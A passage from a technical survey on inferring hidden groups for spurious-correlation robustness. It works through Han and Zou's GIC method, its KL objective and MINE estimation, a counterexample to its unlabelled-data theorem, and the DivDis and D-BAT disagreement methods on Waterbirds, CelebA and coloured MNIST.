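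If test images are used as comparison data, even without their labels, accuracy on them may overstate accuracy on new images because the attribute classifier has adapted to those particular images. The simplest solution is to draw the comparison data from one part of the test set and evaluate on the rest. Using 3,000 of the 5,794 Waterbirds test images for comparison would leave about 310 waterbirds on land for evaluation. Bissoto and colleagues likewise fit their grouping method on the validation set and apply it to a separate test set.

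*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) instead combines the Waterbirds validation and test sets into 6,993 images of target data. That suits transfer learning, where the aim is to predict well on one target. But it leaves no balanced images for measuring how well a model does on new data with that mix.

Han and Zou recommend sampling from the test set, but their experiments with unlabelled comparison data use the validation set with its labels removed. In one of these experiments, on coloured MNIST, GIC predicted the colour much less accurately with 10 to 1,000 labelled images than with 3,000 to 10,000 unlabelled images, and the final model's worst-group accuracy was also lower.

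The experiment changed the size and the labels at the same time, so it can't show directly which mattered. In Han and Zou's main results, which used the full validation set of 10,000 images, worst-group accuracy was 72.2% with labels and 71.7% without. Labels made little difference at that size, which suggests that the small samples did badly because they were small.

Someone who already knew that colour was the attribute could tell from a hundred images that it matched the class 50% of the time rather than 80%. GIC probably needs more because it has to find the attribute among many features, some of which will seem to change by chance in a small sample.

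### Unlabelled data with the same skew

Deployment data can also have the same skew as the training data. Jain and colleagues tested both possibilities with co-training, a method in which two models learn from each other's predictions on unlabelled data. They reversed the usual CelebA task, making gender the label and hair colour the spurious attribute. The labelled data consisted of 500 blond women and 500 non-blond men, so hair colour predicted the label perfectly.

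They chose two models that use different information from the images. The first receives only the outlines from an edge detector, which removes most of the information about hair colour. The second, a BagNet, processes only small patches of the image and relies heavily on colour and texture. Each model labels the unlabelled images for which its predictions are most confident, and both then train on the combined labels. This process repeats with another 5% of the unlabelled data each time until none is left. Finally, a standard network trains from scratch on the labelled data and the models' labels.

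Jain and colleagues tried this with two sets of 4,000 unlabelled images each. The balanced set had 1,000 images from each group, and the skewed set again contained only blond women and non-blond men. The table shows average accuracy on the test set.

| Model | Labelled data only | With balanced unlabelled data | With skewed unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge model | 80.9% | 89.6% | 82.2% |
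| Patch model (BagNet) | 69.4% | 91.4% | 76.5% |
| Standard network | 67.1% | 92.0% | 78.5% |

The patch model gained 22 points from the balanced data and 7 from the skewed data. Since both sets were the same size, the difference in mix explains most of the benefit. Jain and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the edge model's mistakes. The edge model's input doesn't include hair colour, so it sometimes labels a blond woman as a man. These errors weaken the link between hair colour and label in the patch model's training data.

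That gain depended on knowing in advance that an edge detector would hide the spurious attribute. Someone who doesn't know what it is can't choose such a model on purpose, and comparing two datasets with the same group mix won't reveal the attribute.

A different mix doesn't help every method either. When the patch model trained on its own predictions for the balanced data, without the edge model, its accuracy fell from 69.4% to 64.9%. It had labelled many blond men as women, and training on these labels strengthened its reliance on hair colour. Methods that make models disagree on unlabelled data are also sensitive to the spurious ratio in that data.

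### Data from another site or period

Data from another hospital, region or year may already have class labels, but using it can require agreements between institutions and reformatting. Its group mix can be expected to differ mainly because the causes of a spurious correlation are often local. For example, birdwatchers in a wetland and in a dry region will photograph the same species against different backgrounds.

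Data from a new site can't help if the site itself is the spurious attribute. The pneumonia detector from the first section relied on hospital-specific markers. X-rays from a third hospital would carry a marker that never occurs in the training data, so the comparison data would not contain the same groups. Data from a later period at the original hospitals would be more useful.

Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of X-rays, and 40% of those from the first show pneumonia, compared with 10% from the second. The second hospital then supplies a fifth of the pneumonia cases. If both rates are 20% the following summer, it supplies half of the cases, and its marker no longer predicts the disease. How pneumonia looks in the lungs should have changed much less.

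Data from a new site is usually collected with different cameras and procedures too, so it is especially important to check how easily a classifier can tell the datasets apart within a class. Data from a later period at the same site is less likely to differ in these ways, unless the equipment was replaced.

The source of the comparison data also affects what a test result means. If hospital B supplies both the comparison data and the test data, the result measures performance at a hospital whose data the method has already used. Testing performance at new hospitals requires data from a third hospital. Comparison and test data from consecutive months can also include the same patients. Bissoto and colleagues avoided this kind of overlap in a skin lesion dataset by assigning patients, not individual images, to the training, validation and test sets.

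### Resampling the training data

If no second dataset is available, Han and Zou propose making one from the training set. Like JTT, they start from the mistakes of an ERM model. Their recipe for coloured MNIST has five steps:

1. Train an ERM model on the 30,000 training images.
2. Put the images that it misclassifies into an error set and the others into a non-error set.
3. Draw the same number of images from each set. A sampling rate of 1% means 300 images from each, because 300 is 1% of the whole training set.
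4. Use these 600 images as labelled comparison data and the other 29,400 as training data.
5. Train GIC on the two parts, then use it to predict the attribute of every original training image.

The recipe requires one extra round of training and leaves the test set untouched. On coloured MNIST, GIC predicted colour more accurately as the sampling rate rose. At a rate of about 10%, it was as accurate as it was with the labelled validation set.

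Some arithmetic suggests why. If the ERM model went by colour alone, it would misclassify the 6,000 images with an unusual colour. At a rate of 10%, the comparison set would contain 3,000 of these and 3,000 others, so colour would match the class in half of its images, as in the validation set. In the remaining 24,000 images, colour would match the class in 87.5%. It is realistic to assume that the model relies on colour, because Han and Zou's model scored 12.9% on the test set, close to the 10% that a model using only colour would score.

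The recipe would make GIC wrongly identify shape as the spurious attribute if the ERM model classified digits by their shape. Shape disagrees with the label in a quarter of the images, and these would form the error set. At the same sampling rate, shape would agree with the label in 50% of the comparison images and 81% of the remaining ones. Colour would agree with the label in about 80% of the images in both sets, provided that it doesn't depend on shape within a class.

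Resampling adds no information from outside the training data, so the limit that Lin and colleagues proved for methods that use a single pool of inputs and labels still applies to it. Resampling works when the ERM model's mistakes reflect the spurious attribute. A real second dataset is valuable because it does not require this assumption.

The ERM model also has to make mistakes, so choosing when to stop training is difficult, as it is for JTT. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a signal that still works once the model is fully trained. Applying a fixed perturbation to the inputs changes the model's predictions far more often for images that break the spurious correlation. Using these images to rebalance training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. In principle, the same signal could replace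 the error set in Han and Zou's recipe, although Kumar used it only for rebalancing.

For Waterbirds and CelebA, Han and Zou judged that the training set alone would yield too little comparison data, so they combined the training and validation sets and split the result in half. An ERM model trained on each half classified the images in the other, so it could not have memorized them. Han and Zou merged the errors from both halves, drew comparison data from the error and non-error sets, and trained GIC. They then repeated the process, using the first GIC model to form the error and non-error sets.

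The table compares worst-group accuracy when the final model trains with Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training examples.

| Comparison data | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set with class labels | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Validation set without labels | 71.7% | 85.4% | 89.5% |
| Resampled data | 72.2% | 85.7% | 87.5% |

The Waterbirds and CelebA runs both included the validation data, which resampling is supposed to replace, so their results do not show that training data alone is enough. In Waterbirds, the validation data raised the number of minority images from 240 to 839. In CelebA, it added only 182 blond men to the existing 1,387, so it probably mattered less. Coloured MNIST is the only one of the three where the comparison data came entirely from the training set, and its ERM model relies almost completely on the spurious attribute.

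The sampling in the Waterbirds and CelebA runs is also unclear. Han and Zou write that they drew "a fixed proportion (50%)" from each set. If this means half of the errors and half of the non-errors, the comparison data and the remainder would have the same group mix, and the first round of sampling would create no difference for GIC to use. Drawing equal numbers from the two sets, as in the coloured MNIST version, would avoid this problem.

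### How much the mix needs to differ

Han and Zou tested how the difference in group mix affects GIC on CelebA. They kept the training set, test set and settings fixed and used the true group labels to give the validation set four different mixes. Worst-group accuracy rose as the validation mix moved further from the training set's. The part of GIC's objective that measures the change between the datasets also rose, which suggests that GIC was responding to the difference.

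In one of the four cases, the comparison data had almost the same group mix as the training data. GIC still had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, but its results varied more between runs than in the other three cases. Han and Zou attribute this variation to GIC having only the strong correlation in the training data to rely on, which steers it towards the spurious attribute less reliably.

ERM is a weak baseline for a method that infers groups. Plain ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% on CelebA. Han and Zou reached 78.5% without any comparison data by inferring groups with an ERM model and training on equal numbers of examples from each. A comparison set with the same group mix as the training data would have to beat 78.5% to be worth using.

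Since a larger difference helps, Han and Zou also tried to enlarge it without true group labels. They trained GIC on CelebA and used it to predict the groups in the labelled validation set. They repeated images from the two smallest predicted groups until each was as large as the second-largest group, then retrained GIC with the adjusted comparison data. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 89.1% when the final model trained on equal numbers of images from each inferred group. The reported variation was 2.2 points before and 0.9 after, so the gain is promising but not large compared with the noise.

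Readjustment can work even if the first predictions are poor. The CelebA validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men. Suppose GIC correctly labels 90% of the blond men but mislabels 5% of the blond women as men. Its predicted group of blond men then contains 164 men and 144 women, so almost half of the group is mislabeled. If the two predicted blond groups are made the same size, the true share of men among the blond images still rises from 6% to 27%.

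However, enlarging the group also repeats the misclassified examples in it. Most of GIC's errors on CelebA come from classifying women with short hair as men, and each of these 144 women would now appear about 27 times. The adjusted data would therefore differ from the training data in hair length as well as gender, and the second GIC model could learn either difference.

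## Training a classifier for the spurious attribute

GIC trains a small classifier to recover the missing attribute column. When the comparison data have class labels, its objective correctly selects the spurious feature in the running example. When they don't, Han and Zou substitute another term for part of the objective, which leads it to select the core feature instead. In their experiments, however, GIC performed almost as well without those labels as with them.

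### Features, classifier and loss

The first step turns each input x into a list of numbers z, its *features*, using a network that then stays fixed. Han and Zou trained a small network from scratch for coloured MNIST, fine-tuned a pretrained image network for Waterbirds, and used pretrained networks unchanged for CelebA and CivilComments. The attribute classifier is a single layer that computes weighted sums of these features and converts the result into a probability, â.

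The classifier is so small that it adds little computing time. Once the features were computed, training it and predicting the attribute took 30 seconds on coloured MNIST and 15 minutes on CivilComments, using one graphics card.

Write t for probabilities in the training data and c for probabilities in the comparison data. When both datasets have class labels, GIC chooses the classifier's weights to minimize

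H(y, â) − γ KL(t(y | â) ‖ c(y | â)).

H(y, â) is the *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for training classifiers. It is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. It is low when â predicts the label well.

The KL term measures how much the relation between output and label differs between the two datasets. For each output value, it compares the label frequencies in the training data with those in the comparison data, using KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), and averages the results over the training data. It is zero if every output value has the same label frequencies in both datasets. Because of the minus sign, a larger difference lowers the loss. The weight γ balances the two terms. Han and Zou used γ = 10 on three benchmarks and γ = 5 on CivilComments. With γ = 0, GIC is ordinary ERM training.

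Han and Zou wanted to maximize the mutual information between label and output, which measures how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is hard to estimate accurately, so they use cross-entropy instead. They justify this with the bound that mutual information is at least H(y) − H(y, â), where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before one knows the output and H(y, â) is the cross-entropy. Their proof uses only the overall frequencies of labels and outputs. H(y) − H(y, â) can then never exceed zero, so the bound holds but is useless. The bound also holds for the ordinary loss, which is computed by comparing label and output example by example. In that case it is exact if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match the actual frequencies.

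### The running example with class labels

Suppose that the classifier has found the attribute. Among the training examples with attribute 1, 90% have label 1, so a calibrated classifier outputs 0.9 for them and 0.1 for the others. Its cross-entropy is

−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325.

In the comparison data, only 60% of the examples with attribute 1 have label 1. The KL term is therefore

0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats,

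where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Attribute 0 gives the same value by symmetry. With γ = 10, the loss is 0.325 − 2.263, or about −1.94.

If the classifier instead learns the core feature, it predicts every label correctly in both datasets, so its cross-entropy, KL term and loss are all zero. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the spurious attribute, which gives a lower loss of −1.94.

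A classifier could also combine the two features. The best of the other yes-or-no rules built from them have a loss of −0.47. One such rule outputs 1 only when both features are 1.

| What the classifier has found | Cross-entropy | KL term | Loss with γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute | 0.325 | 0.226 | −1.94 |
| "Both features are 1" | 0.168 | 0.063 | −0.47 |
| The core feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |

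Cross-entropy alone would favour the core feature, because it predicts the label perfectly. The attribute beats the core feature only if γ is greater than 0.325/0.226, or about 1.44.

To infer the groups, GIC applies the trained classifier to every training example and converts each output into a predicted attribute of 0 or 1. An example's inferred group is its label together with its predicted attribute. In the running example, the 50 training examples with label 1 and predicted attribute 0 form class 1's minority group. The inferred minority groups are the examples whose predicted attribute differs from their label, as in JTT. If the classifier had learned the core feature, its predictions would match every label and both minority groups would be empty.

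A cutoff of 0.5 for this conversion does not suit every dataset. In CelebA's training data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. A calibrated classifier that used only gender would output 0.24 for women and 0.02 for men, so a cutoff of 0.5 would assign everyone the same attribute. Any cutoff between 0.02 and 0.24, such as the overall share of blond people (15%), would separate the women from the men.

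### Estimating the KL term with MINE

The classifier's output is a continuous probability, so few examples share exactly the same value and one cannot simply count the labels for each value. Han and Zou therefore rewrite the KL term as a difference:

KL(t(y | â) ‖ c(y | â)) = KL(t(y, â) ‖ c(y, â)) − KL(t(â) ‖ c(â)).

The first term on the right compares pairs of label and output between the datasets, and the second compares outputs alone. Han and Zou estimate both with MINE, a method that Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. It uses a formula by Donsker and Varadhan, which expresses KL divergence as the solution to an optimization problem:

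KL(p ‖ q) = max over h of { E_p[h] − log E_q[e^h] }.

Here h is any function that gives each sample a score, subject to a technical condition, and E_p and E_q are averages over samples from p and q. The expression in braces is largest when h is log(p/q) plus any constant. MINE uses a neural network for h and trains it to maximize this expression.

For the attribute in the running example, the best score is log(0.9/0.6) = 0.405 when label and attribute match and log(0.1/0.4) = −1.386 when they don't. The average score in the training data is 0.226. In the comparison data, the average of e^h is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the estimate is 0.226 − 0 = 0.226, the correct KL divergence. A poorly trained network might give scores of 0.2 and −0.2, for an estimate of 0.101. If the averages are exact, no choice of scores can give an estimate above the true KL divergence.

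Belghazi and colleagues designed MINE to estimate mutual information, where p describes real pairs of variables and q describes shuffled pairs. GIC needs a version that compares two separate datasets. *CCMI* (2019) notes that MINE extends to other KL divergences in this way, and *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) gives the formula for two sets of samples. Each training step draws a small batch from each dataset, averages the scores over the training batch and e^h over the comparison batch, and adjusts the network to increase the first average minus the logarithm of the second.

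The estimates can be unreliable. The logarithm of a batch average differs systematically from the logarithm of the true average, which *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) describes as a key limitation of MINE. Belghazi and colleagues reduced the resulting bias in training by using a moving average over many batches. They also proved that the estimate converges to the true value with enough data and a suitable network. But *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025) notes that deep network training is a non-convex problem, so training may not find the best scores even if the network could represent them. *CCMI* adds that the estimates are very sensitive to network size, batch size and learning rate.

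GIC has a further difficulty because it calculates its KL term by subtracting one estimate from another. If MINE underestimates the subtracted term, KL(t(â) ‖ c(â)), the result can be higher than the true value, even though both estimates tend to be too low.

When labels are available, there may be a simpler way to compute the KL term, without an extra network. One can treat â as the probability that an example has attribute 1 and sum these probabilities separately for each class and dataset. The sums fill in a four-cell table for each dataset, and the KL term can be computed directly from these tables.

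### The class-balance trap

Any change in the label frequencies for a given output can affect the KL term, and a change in group mix is only one possible cause. For example, if a class becomes rarer, the KL term can be positive even for a core feature.

Suppose that a core feature is slightly noisy. It matches the label for 95% of the examples in each class, in both datasets. Class 1 makes up 50% of the training data but only 20% of the comparison data. In the training data, 95% of the examples where the feature is 1 have label 1. In the comparison data, these examples consist of 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of the dataset with label 1 and 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% with label 0, so only 19/23 = 83% of them have label 1. Where the feature is 0, the share with label 1 falls from 5% to 1.3%. The KL term is

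0.5 × 0.070 + 0.5 × 0.031 = 0.051,

although the feature is not spurious. A noisier core feature does worse. If it matches the label 75% of the time, the same change in class balance gives a KL term of 0.176, not far below the attribute's 0.226 in the running example.

We can correct for this by reweighting the comparison data so that both datasets have the same class balance. Each comparison example with label 1 gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each with label 0 gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The noisy core feature's KL term then returns to zero, while the term stays positive for a spurious attribute whose distribution within a class differs between the datasets.

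In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in methods that split the training data into groups and look for a predictor whose relation to the label is the same in every group. They prove that if the class balance differs between groups, any such predictor must depend on the spurious feature. They correct for this by weighting each example by P(y)/P(y | g), its class's share of all the data divided by that class's share of the example's group g. The weights above apply the same idea with datasets in place of groups.

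Their experiments suggest that the weights matter a lot. They built a version of MNIST where colour and a small patch are both spurious and the best possible classifier based on shape scores about 75%. Their method scored 67.5% on the test set with the weights and 53.5% without them, slightly below ERM's 54.5%. In another run, they inferred the groups from the true spurious features. When they deliberately halved the estimated share of one class, the test score fell from 70.2% to 59.4%.

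Han and Zou do not mention reweighting, and most of their experiments don't need it, because the class balance in Waterbirds and CelebA hardly differs between the training and validation data. But the class balance did change in their CelebA test with four validation mixes. According to their conference slides, blond people make up 15% of the first two sets, 25% of the third and 50% of the fourth. Some of the rise in the KL term across the four sets may therefore come from the change in class balance.

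*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the comparison data as a "carefully selected reference dataset", which seems more accurate than Han and Zou's claim that obtaining it requires no assumptions.

Reweighting assumes that the core feature's accuracy within each class is the same in both datasets. This is plausible if the class produces the feature, as a bird's species produces its shape. It fails if the label is based on the feature. Suppose that annotators mislabel 5% of the pictures of each shape, and that one shape is rarer in the comparison data. The share of each label among pictures of a given shape is then the same in both datasets, so the core feature's KL term is zero without reweighting, and reweighting would make it positive. Users therefore need some idea of how the labels were produced before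 deciding whether to reweight.

### Without class labels

If the comparison data have no labels, c(y | â) is unknown. Han and Zou replace the label in the KL term with the features, which are always available. The loss becomes

H(y, â) − γ KL(t(z | â) ‖ c(z | â)).

The cross-entropy still uses the training labels. To justify the new KL term, Han and Zou offer a theorem, their Theorem 3.1, which states that the labelled term is always at least as large as the unlabelled one:

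KL(t(y | â) ‖ c(y | â)) ≥ KL(t(z | â) ‖ c(z | â)).

If this is true, increasing the right-hand side guarantees a minimum value for the left-hand side.

The proof is easier to follow with a shorter notation. Write D(u | v) for KL(t(u | v) ‖ c(u | v)), the difference between the datasets in how u depends on v. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the difference for a pair of variables into a part for one variable and a part for the other, once the first is known. Applying it to the label y and the features z in both orders gives

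D(y, z | â) = D(y | â) + D(z | y, â),

D(y, z | â) = D(z | â) + D(y | z, â).

The left-hand sides are equal, so

D(y | â) = D(z | â) + D(y | z, â) − D(z | y, â).

Han and Zou then assume that the features within each inferred group (each combination of y and â) have the same distribution in both datasets, which makes D(z | y, â) zero. They also assume that the label and the attribute both depend on the features but are independent of each other given the features, which simplifies D(y | z, â) to D(y | z). Since KL divergence is never negative, the theorem follows.

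The independence assumption is harmless. The classifier computes â from z, so â cannot add any information about the label beyond what z contains. The inequality also holds without this assumption, because D(y | z, â) cannot be negative.

The most important assumption is the one about the inferred groups. If â is the true attribute, this is the central assumption of the earlier section on group mixes, that the groups change in size but not in appearance. But the classifier is trained without the true attribute, and the theorem has to hold for every feature it might learn. Han and Zou simply extend the assumption to the predicted attribute. One line of their proof even uses the predicted attribute for the training data and the true attribute for the comparison data.

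### A counterexample

In the running example, the assumption fails if the classifier has learned the core feature. Its output then equals the label, so each "inferred group" is an entire class. Here the features z are the attribute and the core feature together. Within class 1, the minority's share rises from 10% in one dataset to 40% in the other, so the distribution of z differs between them, and D(z | y, â) is 0.226 instead of zero.

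The unlabelled KL term for the core feature is also 0.226, because the percentages are the same as in the earlier calculation. Among examples whose core feature is 1, the attribute is 1 in 90% of cases in the training data and 60% in the comparison data. The labelled term is 0, so the supposed lower bound is higher than the quantity it should bound.

| What the classifier has found | Labelled KL term | Unlabelled KL term | Labelled loss | Unlabelled loss |
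|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attribute | 0.226 | 0.226 | −1.94 | −1.94 |
| The core feature | 0 | 0.226 | 0 | −2.26 |

For the attribute, the two KL terms are equal, as the theorem allows. But the unlabelled loss is lower for the core feature, so the best classifier under this loss predicts the core feature instead of the attribute. It would agree with every training label and so infer no minority examples. A larger γ would not help, because both features have the same unlabelled KL term.

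This is not an accident of the numbers. GIC applies the same classifier to both datasets, so an image with given features gets the same output wherever it comes from, and D(â | z) is zero. Applying the chain rule to z and â in both orders then gives

D(z | â) = D(z) − D(â).

D(z) is the overall difference in features between the datasets and does not depend on the classifier. Apart from this constant, the unlabelled loss is therefore

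H(y, â) + γ D(â).

GIC without comparison labels is ERM with a penalty on outputs that become more or less common in the comparison data. This loss does not depend on whether the output's relation to the label changes, which is what distinguishes a spurious attribute from a core feature. A coin flip would get the largest possible KL term because heads are equally common in both datasets.

The example in Han and Zou's slides shows the problem even more simply. The training set has 10 landbirds, all on land, and 8 waterbirds, all on water, while the comparison set has 6 birds in each of the four groups. If the comparison set has labels, the KL term is log 2 = 0.693 for the background and 0 for the bird's shape, so GIC correctly chooses the background. Without those labels, background and shape have the same loss, because both predict the training labels perfectly and both go from a 10:8 split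 in the training set to an even one in the comparison set. Swapping the two columns in both datasets would make no detectable difference.

### Why unlabelled data may still have worked

On the benchmarks, the worst-group accuracy of Han and Zou's final models differed by at most a percentage point between labelled and unlabelled comparison data. The group counts help explain this. The table uses the validation set as comparison data and gives the values for a calibrated classifier that has found the true attribute. The unlabelled loss multiplies the value in the last column by γ and adds the result as a penalty.

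| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Labelled KL term | D(â), the change in output frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | 0.169 | 0.373 | 0.121 |
| CelebA | 0.363 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

In coloured MNIST, the label noise is enough to make the classifier learn colour rather than shape. Colour matches the training label 80% of the time and shape only 75%, so colour has the lower cross-entropy (0.500 against 0.562). Both colours and both shape classes are about equally common in each dataset, so neither feature incurs a penalty. The unlabelled loss therefore favours colour, but so would cross-entropy alone. If colour and shape err independently, even a classifier that used both would follow colour when they disagreed, because colour would be right in 57% of those cases.

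In CelebA, where the group mix hardly changes, the two versions of GIC perform similarly because neither KL term contributes much. With γ = 10, the labelled KL term lowers the loss by only 0.002, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.363. A classifier that reliably recognized blond hair would have a lower cross-entropy than one that used gender. Both losses should therefore favour hair colour, so GIC's success on CelebA must have another cause.

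The cause may be that training stops before the classifier reaches the minimum of its loss. Han and Zou trained the CelebA classifier for only 15 epochs, with a small learning rate. Joshi and colleagues found that networks learn gender very early on this dataset. The features also came from a network that had never trained on hair colour, and gender may be easier to predict from them than hair colour. If so, the classifier could learn gender first, and training could stop before hair colour replaced it. This would be the effect JTT relies on when it stops training its first model early.

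Waterbirds is harder to explain. Water backgrounds make up 26% of the training images but 50% of the validation images, so a classifier that predicts the background has a penalty of 10 × 0.121 = 1.21 in the unlabelled loss. A classifier that predicts the bird from its shape has almost no penalty, because the share of waterbirds hardly changes. With cross-entropy added, the background classifier's loss is 1.38, while a perfect bird classifier's loss is close to zero. With labels, the background classifier's loss is lower than the bird classifier's by more than three points.

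Short training could still favour the background, because the classifier trained for 10 epochs and networks learn the background early in Waterbirds. But this explanation is weaker here than for CelebA. Han and Zou had already fine-tuned the feature network on the Waterbirds labels for 100 epochs, so its features probably made the bird's type easy to predict too.

Errors in MINE's estimates are another possibility. The cancellation behind D(z | â) = D(z) − D(â) requires an accurate estimate of how much the features differ between the datasets, and Waterbirds has only 1,199 validation images to compare. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that the variance of estimators like MINE can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. They also found that existing estimators break basic consistency rules, such as that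 processing a variable cannot add information. The loss that GIC minimizes in practice may therefore differ considerably from the exact one, but it is unclear whether the difference favours the background.

Han and Zou report that groups from GIC usually lead to better final models than groups from ERM, but this comparison doesn't show how much the unlabelled KL term contributes. When the final step repeats the inferred minority examples, their ERM results are identical to the ones they list for JTT, so their ERM baseline seems to be JTT's full network rather than GIC's one-layer classifier with γ = 0. Running GIC with γ = 0 and the same features and number of epochs would isolate the effect of the KL term.

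The gap between labelled and unlabelled data is also small partly because Han and Zou use validation group labels to decide when to stop training the final model. With group DRO on Waterbirds, the labelled version led by 1 point under this rule and by 7 points without it. With Mixup, the gap stayed below a point either way. Stopping at the right time may compensate for worse groups in some methods.

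A more direct test would use data in which the core feature predicts the label better than the spurious one and is easier to learn. Lin and colleagues' variant of coloured MNIST, where colour is core and shape is spurious, nearly meets these conditions. With labelled comparison data in which shape matches the label less often, GIC should identify shape as the spurious attribute if γ is large enough. With unlabelled comparison data, it should pick colour and infer the wrong groups. Han and Zou's benchmarks include no such case.

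## Training models to disagree on unlabelled data

Another way to use unlabelled comparison data is to train several classifiers that all fit the training labels but make different predictions on the comparison data. One classifier may then follow the spurious attribute and another the core feature. A person chooses between them afterwards, using a few extra labels or checking what each classifier responds to. GIC's unlabelled objective instead relies on the loss to select the right feature.

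Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain the idea with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could sort them by animal and another by background, and both would fit every training label. The two disagree about a cow in the desert, so the label of one such picture shows which is right.

### Independent predictions: DivDis

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or *heads*, which share the network's features but make separate predictions. For two heads with predictions f₁ and f₂, the loss is

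H(y, f₁) + H(y, f₂) + λ₁ I(f₁; f₂) + λ₂ [KL(p(f₁) ‖ p(y)) + KL(p(f₂) ‖ p(y))].

The two cross-entropies keep both heads accurate on the training data. I(f₁; f₂) is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the comparison data, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The last term compares each head's predicted class frequencies on the comparison data with an expected class balance p(y), such as the training set's. Without this term, a head could fit the training labels but predict the same class for every comparison example, which would make it independent of the other head but useless.

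The mutual information is much easier to estimate than GIC's KL term. With two classes, the heads' predictions can combine in only four ways. Averaging the probability of each combination over a batch of comparison examples gives a two-by-two table, which is enough to compute the mutual information.

Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because two heads can disagree while using the same feature. If one head predicts "waterbird" for water backgrounds and "landbird" for land backgrounds, and the other does the reverse, they disagree about every comparison image, but both rely on the background. The mutual information between their predictions is as high as if they always agreed, so the DivDis loss penalizes this solution.

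### Outright disagreement: D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, which does aim for maximum disagreement. It first trains an ordinary ERM model. It then trains a second, separate model on the training labels with an added penalty, weighted by α, for agreeing with the first model on the comparison data. For each comparison example, the penalty is

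−log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁(0) is the first model's probability for class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew its prediction at random from its own probabilities. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, this chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If one of them gives it 0.1 instead, the chance is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once but found it unstable.

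The justification for D-BAT is a worst-case argument. If some unknown rule is correct on both the training and the comparison data, it must be among the rules that fit the training data. The first model's error on the comparison data therefore cannot exceed its disagreement with whichever of these rules differs from it most on that data. D-BAT's second model approximates that most different rule. This works well if the first model is wrong about almost all of the comparison data, but in most datasets a spurious attribute still points to the correct label for some examples.

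### From heads to groups

A head whose predictions track the attribute can replace GIC's attribute classifier. As in GIC, combining these predictions with the training labels gives the groups.

In the running example, the two heads also disagree on exactly the 100 minority examples in the training data, so one could find these examples without knowing which head follows the attribute. But this only works if the core feature always matches the label. In coloured MNIST, colour matches the training label 80% of the time and shape 75%. If their errors are independent, a colour head and a shape head disagree on 35% of the images, and only 43% of those have a colour that is unusual for their label. Comparing the colour head's predictions with the labels would identify the groups correctly, so it is worth finding out which head follows colour.

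A large network can also memorize the minority examples, which lowers the attribute head's cross-entropy. The head's predictions would then match the labels in the training set, even though it follows the attribute on new images. Training on one half of the data and predicting the attribute on the other half would avoid this.

Lee and colleagues use the head that follows the core feature as their final classifier and do not infer groups. The accuracies they report therefore measure how well this head classifies new examples, and are only indirect evidence of how well the other head would sort the training examples into groups.

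### Choosing between the heads

The loss treats the heads symmetrically, so it cannot determine which one follows the core feature. Lee and colleagues suggest three ways to decide.

- *Active querying.* Rank the comparison examples by how much the heads' predictions differ, ask someone to label the top few, and keep the head that gets more of them right.
- *Random querying.* Label a random sample of the comparison data instead. This can happen before training, but some labels will go to examples on which the heads agree, and these labels don't help.
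- *Inspecting the training data.* Use a tool such as Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions behind a prediction, to see what each head responds to. This requires no labels from the comparison data, but someone must be able to recognize the core feature.

In the running example, the heads disagree on 400 of the 1,000 comparison examples, and the core head is right about all 400. Active querying therefore needs one label. With random querying, the chance that six labels all fall on examples where the heads agree is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Lee and colleagues also derive a general guarantee, which covers heads that both make mistakes. To choose the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

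m = 2 (log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

random labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads, a difference of 0.4 and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, this gives 55 labels, far more than the example actually needs.

Active querying is closely related to an older approach, disagreement-based active learning. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes this approach as requesting labels only for examples on which the rules that still fit the data disagree. A single model's uncertainty would be a worse guide to which examples to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can be highly confident on examples it gets wrong, so selecting examples by its uncertainty would miss the cow in the desert.

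### Tests with complete correlation

Lee and colleagues mostly tested DivDis on a harder problem than the ones in earlier sections. They removed every minority example from the training data, so the spurious attribute predicted the label perfectly. They used the original validation set as unlabelled comparison data. "CC" in the names of these datasets stands for "complete correlation". The table gives worst-group accuracy.

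| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC-1 | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
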